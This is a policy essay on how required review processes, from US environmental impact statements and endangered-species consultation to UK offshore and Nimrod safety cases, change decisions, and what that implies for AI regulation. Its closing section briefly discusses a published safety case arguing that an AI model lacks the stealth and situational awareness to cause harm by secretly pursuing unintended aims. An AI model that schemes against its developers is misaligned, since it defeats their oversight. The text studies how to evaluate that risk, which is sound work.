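Researchers who study safety committees rarely know what managers would have done without one. Environmental law produces better records because it often requires agencies to publish a draft plan, take comments and then publish a final plan. Four environmental duties provide useful evidence on how much a required process can change decisions when the law leaves most of the outcome open. The first three bind public bodies but also affect companies that need their permission. The fourth binds firms directly, so it is the closest to a duty on AI developers.

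| Duty | Who owes it | What the duty rules out once the process is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact statements (US) | Federal agencies | Nothing |
| Consultation on endangered species (US) | Federal agencies | Actions likely to jeopardize a listed species |
| Consultation with Indigenous peoples (Canada) | Governments | Ignoring serious concerns that the government could reasonably accommodate |
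| Pollution planning (14 US states) | Factories | Nothing |

### Impact statements and the deer of the Methow Valley

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires a federal agency to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must describe the expected harm and the alternatives. The agency first circulates a draft to other agencies, affected tribes and the public, and must respond to responsible opposing views in the final version.

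A dispute over a ski resort settled how much the Act demands after that. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Forest Service studied five levels of development for a mountain in Washington State, in a statement of almost 150 pages with 12 appendices. The Service estimated that the local mule deer herd might shrink by 15%, while the state's game department thought the loss could exceed 50%. The Service summarised the state's view in its statement and approved the second-largest option, with 16 lifts and room for 8,200 skiers.

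An appeals court held that the Service needed a complete plan to limit the damage before approving the resort. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the Service had to discuss ways of protecting the deer but didn't have to adopt any. It could lawfully have approved the resort even if that meant losing the whole herd. The Court wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

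The Court nevertheless thought the procedures "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision". It reasoned that officials would learn about a harm before committing money to the project, and that publishing the statement would give critics information they could use. It cited no data on whether the procedures have these effects.

Ruple and Capone (2016), in *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate*, assessed impact statements for oil and gas projects in the Mountain West. The projects' impacts fell mainly between the draft and final statements, with only minor reductions between the final statement and the decision. Other laws, such as the Clean Air Act, and changes in technology or the economy may explain part of the fall, but Ruple and Capone concluded that they don't adequately explain all of it. Impacts fell further where the agency had considered more alternatives.

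The timing suggests that the comments mattered, since outsiders comment on the draft before the agency writes the final version. But agencies only predicted these impacts, and nobody has to check afterwards whether the wells did more damage than predicted. An agency that expects objections could also propose a larger project than it wants and then scale it back. The finding about alternatives has a similar problem, because agencies probably study more alternatives for large and controversial projects, which have the most to cut.

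Even with these doubts, the result is relevant to California's AI law, which doesn't require a developer to publish a draft of its release report or respond to comments on that draft. The law therefore has no equivalent of the stage at which the oil and gas projects changed most.

The Supreme Court has since made NEPA easier to satisfy. In May 2025 it ruled 8–0 for a federal board that had authorised an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. The board didn't have to study the effects of upstream and downstream projects that were separate from the railway in time and place (Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, 2025). Judges must defer substantially to agencies on matters such as which alternatives to study and in how much detail, as long as the agencies' choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness" (Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously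 Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA*). Even if a court finds a review inadequate, it doesn't always have to set aside the approval while the agency redoes the review (Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*).

In the earlier model of a company choosing between real change and paperwork, the first part of this ruling lowers q, the chance that a reviewer sees through the paperwork, and the second lowers L, the loss that follows. An agency that cares only about cost now has less reason to write an honest statement. The size of this effect depends on how often the threat of a lawsuit changed agencies' behaviour before the ruling. *Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward* (Adelman, Engels and colleagues, 2025) rejects the common beliefs that federal reviews cause most project delays and that opponents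 routinely use lawsuits to block infrastructure. If this is right, litigation was already a weaker threat than many of NEPA's critics assumed. Ruple and Capone's results date from before the ruling, so the same duty might now produce smaller reductions.

### Endangered species: two readings of the same count

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 requires federal agencies to consult wildlife experts about any action that may affect a protected species. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Consultations with Federal Agencies* (2025) describes the steps. The agency behind a project first talks to the Service informally. If the Service agrees in writing that the project is unlikely to harm the species, the consultation ends. Otherwise the Service writes a formal opinion on whether the project would jeopardize the species' survival or damage habitat the government has designated as critical. If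 so, the Service must suggest any alternatives that would let the project go ahead.

Unlike NEPA, this duty is backed by a prohibition on agency actions likely to jeopardize a listed species. An agency can in theory disregard the experts' opinion, but few do. The duty therefore ranks between a duty to consult and a duty to obtain a regulator's acceptance.

In *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision*, Malcom and Li (2015) analysed the outcome and length of all 88,290 consultations that the Service recorded from January 2008 to April 2015. Only two ended with a finding of jeopardy, and no finding stopped a project. About 92% of the consultations never went beyond the informal stage.

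Ya-Wei Li of the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife told a congressional subcommittee about the two exceptions (Li, 2017, *Testimony of Ya-Wei Li*). In one, the Forest Service revised its plan to use fire retardants in national forests, and the wildlife experts then found no jeopardy. In the other, a Californian water project that affected a small fish called the delta smelt could proceed if its operators adopted measures to reduce and partly offset the harm.

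Earlier counts also found that few projects were blocked, but the rate of jeopardy findings used to be much higher. The table combines Li's figures with older ones from Clark (2016), who was then the president of Defenders of Wildlife. It also includes figures from *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection* (Evans, Malcom and Li, 2019), a study of the National Marine Fisheries Service, which handles most marine species and salmon.

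| Reviewing agency and period | Consultations | Jeopardy findings | Share | Projects stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and Wildlife Service, 1979–81 | 10,762 | 173 | 1.6% | 2 |
| Fish and Wildlife Service, 1987–91 | 73,560 | 350 | 0.5% | 18 |
| Fish and Wildlife Service, 2008–15 | 88,290 | 2 | 0.002% | 0 |
| Marine Fisheries Service, 2000–17 | 24,893 | 72 | 0.3% | 0 |

The recent figures could mean that the process has become ineffective, or that agencies have learned to change harmful projects before the experts write a formal opinion. The number of jeopardy findings can't show which is true. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 projects would jeopardize a species as first designed. The record will contain one jeopardy finding if the agencies fix 49 of them during informal talks, but also if the experts are short of time and clear 49 without proper review.

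The Fish and Wildlife Service favours the second reading. It says that many projects would have harmed species as initially planned, but that agencies changed the designs during informal consultation. It doesn't count these changes, and it has an obvious interest in claiming that consultation works. It assisted agencies nearly 147,000 times in fiscal year 2024, and more than 142,000 of those cases went through an online system that can produce species lists and screen projects automatically. Much of this work can't have involved a lot of discussion.

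*Critical Habitat and the Challenge of Regulating Small Harms* (Owen, 2012) provides better evidence. Owen reviewed 4,048 formal opinions on fish from 2005 to 2009 and interviewed biologists at both wildlife agencies. One biologist said that they occasionally send an agency a draft opinion that finds jeopardy, and that the agency usually changes the project, so the final opinion contains no such finding. Others said that they routinely ask agencies to include protective measures in a project's description, so that those measures don't appear as conditions in the opinion either.

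Owen also read 138 of the opinions closely. Although none found jeopardy, 96% imposed measures to reduce the number of animals the project would kill or harm. For example, builders had to replant vegetation that shaded a stream, or work only in seasons when few of the fish were present. Owen thought these measures would probably help, but he didn't have the monitoring data to check.

The marine data also show that the experts sometimes reject an agency's own assessment. Evans and colleagues compared each agency's assessment with the experts' final conclusion. In 22 consultations, the agency had concluded that its action was unlikely to harm a species, but the Marine Fisheries Service found that it would jeopardize that species' existence. If the agencies' own assessments had been final, all 22 actions would have gone ahead as designed, but the Act allowed them to proceed only with changes.

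Evans and colleagues had no data on what later happened to the animals, so they had to assume that the experts were usually right. The experts certainly have more relevant knowledge, and the agencies have projects to finish, which could lead them to underestimate harm. But agencies can also overestimate it, and in work on waterways they did so often enough to cause 159 unnecessary formal consultations.

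There is also a good deal of evidence that these duties have little effect, some of it from the same people. Li found it "difficult to believe" that early changes explained every case over seven years, since some of the projects were highly controversial and their sponsors cared mainly about getting them done. He worried that a service with a shrinking budget and under growing political pressure was approving projects it should have changed more. The reviewing office also seems to matter. In Owen's data, the Fish and Wildlife Service found jeopardy in 7.2% of the fish opinions, but in only 2.4% without those from one Utah field office.

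The two wildlife agencies also read one of their main powers narrowly. The Act forbids the "adverse modification" of critical habitat, and Owen points out that it makes no exception for small changes. In the 1980s the agencies defined the phrase to cover only changes that appreciably reduce the habitat's value. Courts rejected the definition, and in 2004 and 2005 the agencies told their staff to stop using it. But of the 138 opinions that Owen read closely, 44 predicted that a project would leave habitat worse overall, and none of these found adverse modification. The usual reason was that the project affected only a small part of the habitat. Some opinions gave this reason within a few paragraphs of acknowledging that many small projects were together degrading the habitat.

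This is close to technical evasion, except that the reviewer does it. An AI regulator could easily do the same by comparing each new model only with the one before. It might then find every increase in risk too small to matter, even if ten such increases added up to a serious danger. Courts cannot be relied on to notice. Owen found only 26 rulings on adverse modification in the Act's first 38 years, although challengers won 19.

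The two readings are probably right about different projects. Consultation regularly changes how agencies carry out a project but very rarely prevents one. The equivalent in AI would be a developer that almost never cancelled a release but agreed to test in more languages or add a filter, changes that could still be worth having.

Some of the argument over Malcom and Li's numbers was about cost rather than protection. Defenders of Wildlife used them as evidence that the Act does little economic damage. Nossaman, a law firm whose clients include utilities and corporations, objected in *Widely Divergent Views of Section 7 Consultation Described in PNAS Articles* that neither the number of jeopardy findings nor the length of a consultation measures the burden on a project. The median formal consultation took 62 days, but the Service decides when to start counting, and it doesn't collect data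 on what the changes cost. The objection seems right, but it complicates both sides' arguments, because if agencies make expensive changes early, consultation may protect more species than the count suggests and also cost more.

Comparing a project's final design with a dated first design, filed before any talks, would show whether consultation changed it. An AI law could require AI developers to file a test plan in the same way at little expense, though they might then hold the real discussions before filing it.

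An AI law that copied the consultation duty without the prohibition could lose much of the effect. Earlier government research that Owen cites found that agencies do quite a bit to avoid a jeopardy opinion. A developer would have no similar reason to make early concessions if the worst formal finding it could receive were that it should have explained itself better.

### Trans Mountain: consulting twice

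Canadian governments have a constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples before decisions that might harm their rights, and to accommodate their concerns where appropriate. The Trans Mountain oil pipeline expansion is an unusually informative case because the federal government consulted on it both before and after a court ruling.

The Trans Mountain pipeline runs from Edmonton to the coast near Vancouver, and the expansion would almost triple its capacity. The federal cabinet approved the expansion in November 2016, but the Federal Court of Appeal quashed the approval in August 2018 in *Tsleil-Waututh Nation v. Canada*. The court accepted that the government had acted in good faith and designed a reasonable process. But it found that in the last phase of the consultation, officials had mostly recorded people's concerns and passed them on to ministers. The officials had little authority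 to respond, and they wrongly believed the cabinet couldn't add to the conditions the energy regulator had recommended. The court also faulted the regulator for leaving tanker traffic out of its environmental assessment.

A consultation can evidently fail without anyone acting in bad faith. The court didn't have to decide whether officials were secretly unwilling to be persuaded, because it could see that the people at the meetings had no power to change anything. The American labour board uses a similar test for negotiators.

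The government reopened the consultation in October 2018. It gave its officials a mandate to discuss accommodation and appointed Frank Iacobucci, a retired Supreme Court judge, to oversee the work. In June 2019 the cabinet approved the expansion again, subject to 156 conditions. It had amended six of them in response to Indigenous groups' concerns:

- Condition 6, on tracking the company's commitments
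- Condition 91, on preventing and responding to marine spills
- Condition 98, on Indigenous participation in monitoring construction
- Condition 100, on heritage resources and sacred and cultural sites
- Condition 124, on the emergency response programme
- Condition 151, on environmental monitoring after construction

The government also promised programmes of its own, including work to make ships quieter and to restore fish habitat.

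Several First Nations went back to court, arguing that the government had again made up its mind in advance. They had some reason for suspicion, because the government had bought the pipeline in 2018 and was deciding whether to approve its own project. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against them in February 2020, in *Coldwater First Nation v. Canada*. The court called the new consultation "anything but a rubber-stamping exercise" and cited the amended conditions as evidence. It also held that the duty doesn't give Indigenous peoples a veto. The expanded pipeline opened in May 2024.

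The first ruling changed how the government consulted, and the second consultation changed some of the terms but not whether the pipeline went ahead. About 4% of the conditions were amended, mostly those on planning, monitoring and reporting. Opponents who feared a tanker spill could fairly say that they got a better spill plan instead of the reduction in tankers they wanted.

The ruling had an effect because it took away the approval, much as the French orders took away workplace AI tools. Construction stopped, and nearly ten months passed before the second approval. But a government that badly wants a project can treat the second consultation as just a step toward approval, and the court's emphasis on amended conditions may encourage officials to look for a few harmless conditions to amend.

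### Factories that only had to plan

The last duty involves even less outside pressure. By the 1990s, 14 American states had laws that required factories to plan how to reduce toxic pollution. A factory had to study its production processes, look for ways to use or release less of the listed chemicals, and set goals. It generally didn't have to carry out the plan. In Massachusetts, for example, a certified planner had to approve the plan and the factory had to update it every two years, but managers could decide that none of the plan's options was worth pursuing.

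In her 2007 study, *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, the economist Lori Bennear tested whether these laws made a difference. She used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which plants report their own releases. She compared the change in releases at plants that became subject to a planning law with the change over the same years at plants that were not.

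Releases fell by about 30% more at plants subject to the laws than at other plants. Plants subject to the laws were also more likely to report changes that prevented pollution at its source, such as replacing a chemical or changing a process. Bennear could detect the effect on releases for only about six years after a state adopted its law.

Thirty percent is a large effect for a law that orders no reductions. Most likely, managers had never looked carefully at how their plants used chemicals, and found savings when they did. This is another example of the learning route, although the firms learned from their own studies rather than from critics. The fading effect fits this explanation, because a plant can find an easy saving only once. The effect may also have faded because later plans became routine paperwork, but the data on releases can't distinguish between these explanations.

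The true effect may be smaller. States that passed planning laws may also have been putting other pressure on polluters. Plants also have to report a chemical only if they use more than a threshold amount, so a plant whose use falls just below it appears to have cut its releases to zero. Bennear estimated in a 2008 study that this could account for up to 40% of the apparent fall in releases in Massachusetts. A plant that cut its chemical use to get below the threshold did make a real change, but a much smaller one than its apparent drop to zero.

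Of the four duties, this one most resembles California's requirement that AI developers write a safety framework. Both make a firm examine its own risks and choose its own measures, though California also requires the developer to follow what it writes. But many of the measures a factory finds will pay for themselves, because a factory that wastes less solvent also buys less. An AI developer that studies its testing may discover that it ought to spend another month on it, which costs money and mostly benefits other people. In the earlier model's terms, planning helped factories find out that B was higher than they thought, but for an AI developer B may really be low.

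A planning law for AI would probably work best on cheap measures that developers have neglected, such as restricting which employees can copy a model's weights or writing down who can halt a release. Researchers would also need to track the law's effects for a long time, because a study of California's law in 2028 could find a real improvement that disappears by 2033.

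## Safety cases in offshore oil and military aviation

Factories covered by the American planning laws had to write a plan, but no regulator had to agree that it was good enough. Britain's rule for offshore oil and gas is stricter. The company that runs a platform or drilling rig must write a safety case, an argument that the installation is safe enough, and can't legally operate the installation until a regulator has accepted the safety case. This requirement is the fifth rung of the ladder of duties. Britain's Ministry of Defence also used safety cases for its aircraft, but the ministry both ran the aircraft and oversaw their safety. None of the evidence in this section comes from AI.

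### How acceptance works

On 6 July 1988, gas condensate leaked from a pump on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and exploded. The disaster killed 167 people. Until then the government had regulated offshore safety mainly through detailed rules. According to *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, oil companies that followed these rules had little incentive to study the particular risks of their platforms.

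Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in 1990. The first was that every operator should submit a safety case for each of its installations. Regulations followed in 1992 and took effect in May 1993, with a new regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in charge.

A safety case must show that the company has adequate systems for managing safety. It must also identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show that the company has reduced the risks to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable. Peter Wilkinson, who worked for HSE's offshore division for ten years and helped develop the regime, explains in *Safety Cases* (2002) that "reasonably" lets the company take cost into account, but that the greater the risk, the more it has to spend. The company must also consult the workers' safety representatives when it prepares the case.

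The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes how HSE's specialists assess a safety case. They normally discuss any concerns informally, then send a written "issue note" about any that remain. The company must resolve a Level 1 issue before HSE will accept the case, while a Level 2 issue may prevent acceptance. Existing installations could keep running while HSE assessed their cases, but only until 30 November 1995. Once HSE has accepted a case, the company commits an offence if it doesn't run the installation as the case describes.

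A platform that can't operate earns nothing, so the power to refuse a safety case makes L, the earlier model's term for the loss from a failed paper response, very large. Even a weak reviewer could be enough to deter a paper response if the company believes the regulator would actually refuse.

### What the regulator did with its power

By the end of March 1995, companies had submitted safety cases for all 216 existing installations. HSE had accepted 89, and no dispute had led to a refusal. The number of refusals is not very informative by itself, as with jeopardy findings under the Endangered Species Act, but HSE kept better records of what happened before each decision. It had sent 13 Level 1 notes and 575 Level 2 notes, and companies had resolved all but 43 of them.

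HSE looked at how companies had responded to the notes on a limited number of safety cases. About 10% of the notes led to changes in equipment or significant changes in management systems. The rest changed only the document, with 45% leading the company to clarify its argument and 45% to supply more information. Some of these may still have been useful, since a clearer argument can show that the installation was already safe.

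The physical changes were sometimes large. The owner of one floating platform replaced six mooring lines, and the owner of a drilling rig agreed to add heat protection along the route to the lifeboats. The main changes cost from about £10,000 to £8 million. In another case, HSE objected that a rig's owner had not shown that the risks to people were tolerable and was not committed to upgrading the rig. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain, apparently because HSE had the power to refuse the case.

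Companies also made changes before HSE had read their safety cases. Wilkinson describes an operator that expected the regulations and moved its workers' accommodation onto a separate structure, joined to the rest by a 70-metre bridge. The company chose that length by predicting what would happen if a pipeline on the main complex failed. Another operator, while preparing its case, found long stretches of pipe without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on the problem. Wilkinson had an interest in picking good examples, but the first operator is unlikely to have built the bridge just to improve its paperwork.

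HSE may also have been too easy to satisfy. It had to decide on every existing installation by November 1995 and used the number of acceptances as a principal measure of progress, which gave it a reason to be less strict. The number of Level 1 and Level 2 notes fell significantly after May 1994, which HSE attributed to changes in how its staff used them.

Timing was another problem. Companies planning a new installation had to submit a safety case for the design, so that HSE could comment while the design could still change. Some of the first 13 arrived too late for HSE's assessment to have much effect on the project. HSE thought this was partly because the cases it received were so detailed. A company can't describe a design in detail until it has done most of the design work, and by then changes are expensive. An AI developer would have the same difficulty, because nobody can test a model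 before training it.

### What managers, workers and risk estimates showed

HSE hired researchers at Aberdeen University to ask the industry about the regulations. They interviewed 78 managers at 25 companies and found broad support for safety cases, along with many complaints about paperwork. Nine of the 21 companies that had to submit safety cases said the regulations had directly influenced their systems for managing safety. Ten of the other 12 said the main influence had been Cullen's report. Those companies may have been preparing for regulations they knew the report would lead to, so the legal duty may still have mattered. Three smaller companies were too busy to take part, and they may have found the duty more of a burden.

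The researchers estimated that the regulations had cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. The companies they surveyed could quantify less than £20 million of benefits. HSE had expected the benefits to build up over 15 years, mostly through fewer accidents, so this early comparison is weak evidence of whether the regulations were worth the money.

The researchers also gave questionnaires to workers on their way offshore, and 1,102 replied. Of these, 72% said that requiring every installation to have an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. But about 19% of safety representatives didn't know that managers had to consult them on the safety case, and representatives were less likely to know this than other workers. Some had left the role before safety cases came in, which may explain part of the result. About a third of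 representatives also felt inadequately informed about the safety case, and few regularly used their rights beyond reading it. As with the safety committees in Pennsylvania, many people weren't really performing the role the law had created.

HSE's own study used 13 safety cases that contained enough data to compare the risk of death before and after planned improvements. The companies' estimates implied about 4 expected deaths a year across the 13 installations before the improvements and 1.2 afterwards, a fall of 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. The published figures imply that expected deaths at the other ten installations would fall by about half.

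These were predictions by the companies or their contractors, not counts of deaths. A company that wants its safety case accepted has a good reason to predict that its improvements will work. HSE also warned that some of the improvements had other causes. For example, the three old platforms were undergoing major modifications partly for commercial reasons.

### Seventeen years of leaks

Acheampong and colleagues studied the later period using records of oil and gas leaks in British waters from 1995 to 2011. Leaks are a useful measure because a leak started the Piper Alpha disaster and they are common enough to count. The economists grouped installations by type, age, location and water depth, and estimated that leaks per installation fell by 3.2% a year within these groups. At that rate, leaks would have been about 40% less frequent in 2011 than in 1995. A second model, which allowed for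 more variation between groups, gave a fall of 3.6% a year.

The downward trend was no longer statistically significant when the economists added the price of oil to either model, which weakens the result. Oil prices can affect how much companies spend on safety and how hard they run their platforms. But prices also rose over much of the period, so the models may have been unable to separate the effect of prices from that of time.

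The economists also estimated each year separately, and these figures don't look much like a steady decline.

| Year | Leaks per installation, relative to 1995 |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 1.02 |
| 2000 | 1.08 |
| 2004 | 1.03 |
| 2006 | 0.74 |
| 2008 | 0.58 |
| 2010 | 0.59 |

Estimates for individual years are imprecise. The 2011 estimate, nearly five times the 1995 level, is probably an error or a quirk of the data, because major leaks fell from 19 in 1997–98 to fewer than 4 in 2011–12. That fall is encouraging, since major leaks are harder to hide than small ones. But the overall leak rate in the table seems to have hardly changed until about 2005, more than a decade after safety cases became compulsory. The regime may have taken that long to work, the revised regulations of 2005 may have helped, or companies may simply have had better equipment by then.

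Acheampong and colleagues credit both the companies and the regulator for the decline, but their data can't show that safety cases caused it, because the data start two years after the regulations took effect. If leaks had fallen from 100 a year to 60 as soon as the regulations came in and then stayed at 60, data starting in 1995 would show no trend, and researchers might conclude that safety cases had failed. If leaks had instead been falling by 3% a year since 1980 because of better technology, data from the same period would show a decline, and researchers might credit it to safety cases.

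A comparison group would help with the second problem. The regulations covered the whole British industry, so it would have to come from abroad, perhaps from the Gulf of Mexico, where American law didn't require safety cases. Differences in reporting would make that comparison difficult.

The study modelled only leaks, not injuries or deaths, though it mentions anecdotal evidence that deaths fell. Better figures on everyday injuries wouldn't show whether the regime works, since a company can prevent falls and crushed fingers while its pipes corrode. The regime is meant to prevent disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha, which are too rare to give a useful trend.

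### Rigs without a regulator, and documents without readers

One small study, *The effectiveness of non-regulated HSE cases in the drilling industry* (Ali, 2023), did have a control group. It looked at a drilling company that had written safety cases for some of its rigs although no law required them. Ali compared incidents on six rigs before and after they got safety cases, and also compared those rigs with the control group. The safety cases did not reduce the risk of major accidents or the number of other incidents.

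This fits the idea that a safety case does little unless a regulator can reject it. But six rigs have so few major accidents that the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The study also mostly tested safety cases that staff made little use of. Most of the 42 rig supervisors who answered a survey did not consider a safety case the most effective way to reduce the risk of major accidents, though they agreed that rigs still needed one.

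People who work under the compulsory regime are much more positive. *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations* (Burger, 2019) reports surveys in which 20 of 21 industry respondents agreed that a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards, as did 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors. These are small samples of people with long experience of one system, and HSE was reviewing its own regime. The respondents' opinions are some evidence that the process is useful, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

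Many of the same people complained about length. Some safety cases now run to over 1,000 pages, and companies told HSE that the length puts workers off reading them. One company respondent dismissed the safety case as something "few people read". In *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, Thompson and Taylor (2018), both consultants themselves, ask whether an 800-page document is any use to the workforce or mainly keeps consultants in well-paid jobs. They found that the number of regulations had grown from 17 to 41 since 1992. A safety case now has to cover subjects including washbasins and natural lighting.

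Safety cases are long partly because they have to be enforceable. Wilkinson recalls that HSE's inspectors at first pressed for a lot of detail, because they needed it to judge the argument and to take action if the company later broke its promises, which is harder when the promises are vague. But each specialist wants detail on a different subject, and the document becomes useless to the people on the platform. Thompson and Taylor suggest a second, shorter version for workers. This would be cheap, although a company might take less care over a version that HSE doesn't have to accept.

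Wilkinson says that some well-managed installations had poor safety cases, while some poor installations had cases that made them look better than they were. HSE therefore inspects installations as well as reviewing their safety cases, sometimes before acceptance and sometimes only afterwards. The inspections after acceptance are important because, as Thompson and Taylor explain, HSE accepts a safety case for the life of the installation. After that, it can comment only if the company makes a material change or doesn't follow its own case.

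Risk calculations can also make a bad design look acceptable. On one gas platform, the main export pipeline ran through a corridor next to the living quarters. According to a risk calculation, nothing needed to change. Engineering judgement favoured changes, and the platform was given stronger blast walls, stronger pipe supports and a system to release pressure automatically. The calculation looks a lot like a post hoc justification. Wilkinson thinks such calculations are valuable but can't replace engineering judgement, partly because data on failures of large, custom-made equipment are scarce.

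### The Nimrod

The Royal Air Force had flown Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft for decades when one of them, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. All 14 people on board died.

The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes, which he traced back more than 30 years. The design put fuel close to pipes at about 400 degrees, and staff had come to treat fuel leaks as normal. Later the air force used its ageing Nimrods more heavily while the ministry went through reorganisation and budget cuts.

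The aircraft's safety case was the best chance to find the danger. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew it up with the ministry's Nimrod project team. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says the work took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. The finished safety case still left 40% of the identified risks open or not properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed XV230. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base helped write it, and few people there knew it existed. The ministry signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

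*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's official report, found that the people involved in the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", so finishing the paperwork seemed more important than finding out whether it was safe. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's excerpt, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism.

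The project also had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ. *The Nimrod Review* found that QinetiQ had supported BAE's work without reading its reports. An outside reviewer who doesn't read the argument may be worse than none, because other people then assume someone has checked it.

The safety case presented the Nimrod as safe in a large amount of paperwork, which gave everyone less reason to look for hazards. It didn't cause the fire, and the aircraft might well have been lost without one. Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases in general had become dangerous by discouraging scrutiny. He listed a dozen faults, including that consultants padded the documents to justify their invoices and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether the process had been followed, but rarely whether the argument was sound.

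Some of these faults had appeared earlier on the railways, which had an outside regulator. Cullen, who also led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, heard that railway companies relied on consultants to write their safety cases and treated the documents as a matter of compliance. A senior railway inspector told him that using outside consultants was "completely ineffective". A former inspector said that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

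Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when people use them properly. He proposed several changes:

- The ministry should call them "risk cases", because their purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety.
- The armed services or their regulator should write them, instead of paying industry to do it.
- The people who fly and maintain an aircraft should have a major role in the work.
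- Each type of aircraft should have a single short risk case, backed by one register of risks.

In December 2009 the defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told Parliament how the government would respond to the Nimrod review. His statement covered a new military aviation authority, changes to how the ministry managed airworthiness, and the ministry's relationship with industry (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009).

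Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own each risk case, whereas offshore the company writes the argument and the regulator challenges it. A regulator will find it harder to challenge an argument it owns. But he was right that the old arrangement left out the people who knew most about the aircraft, and they can be included without having the regulator help write the case.

### Leveson, Wilkinson and the problem of confirmation bias

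Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem is the idea of a safety case itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warns of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to overlook the rest. An engineer whose job is to show that an aircraft is safe will look for reasons why it is, and may never seriously ask how it could catch fire. Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about diagrams that put the conclusion "the system is safe" at the top and arrange the evidence underneath. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which staff spend most of their time writing elaborate arguments for safety and little of it making things safe.

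Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced "much higher accident rates". In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review of her paper, Wilkinson replied that she gave no source for this and that published North Sea data didn't support it. He seems right that the claim had no support, but the data he cited begin only in the late 1990s, so they can't show that safety cases reduced accidents either. He admitted it's hard to separate the effect of safety cases from everything else that changed.

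He also thought that she relied too heavily on the Nimrod and should have quoted more from a 2003 literature review by the Vectra Group. Vectra found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards, sometimes because the company had never examined its operations so systematically before. It found mixed views on whether safety cases improve safety culture. The review is useful, but it covered *perceived* benefits, so it can't replace the missing accident data.

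Wilkinson accepted that confirmation bias is a problem and argued that, to counter it, a competent regulator must rigorously challenge the argument in a safety case, as he said regulators in Britain and Australia do. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also take the bias seriously, although they reject some other criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that engineers write them only at the end of development.

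A regulator might develop the same bias. In *The Next Accident Awaits* (Rae and Ladkin, 2014), an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Rae summarised Leveson's view that a safety case leads the regulator to adopt the mindset of the people presenting it. Ladkin asked why, if the bias is so serious, the engineers who certify civil aircraft don't suffer badly from it. The question is fair, but those engineers also have detailed standards to check a design against. A regulator with only the company's argument has much less to help it notice what the company left out.

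The offshore records partly support Wilkinson. HSE's specialists found 588 serious issues in documents that companies had considered ready to submit, and some of these led to new equipment. The Nimrod also had an outside reviewer, QinetiQ, but it didn't read the reports, and it advised a ministry that wanted the work finished. HSE employed its own specialists and could shut an installation down. That may be why offshore reviewers achieved more, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to tell which advantage mattered most.

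## What outside review of AI safety arguments has changed

Outside experts have started to examine AI developers' safety arguments, much as HSE's specialists examine an oil company's safety case, but the outside experts cannot stop a release. Google DeepMind and Anthropic chose to publish or share the arguments that were reviewed in 2025 and 2026, and no regulator ordered the reviews. These reviews are direct evidence about AI, but they show only what outside criticism can do when a company is willing to hear it.

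### How a safety argument fits together

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its top claim was that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) breaks the case down using a framework called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A claim is a statement that could be true or false, evidence is something like a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

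Simplified, DeepMind's top claim rests on two sub-claims:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, which means knowing what it is and what circumstances it is in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The top claim follows if both sub-claims are true, so a reviewer has to check whether they are. DeepMind supported the first with published research and a comparison with human employees, and the second with tests.

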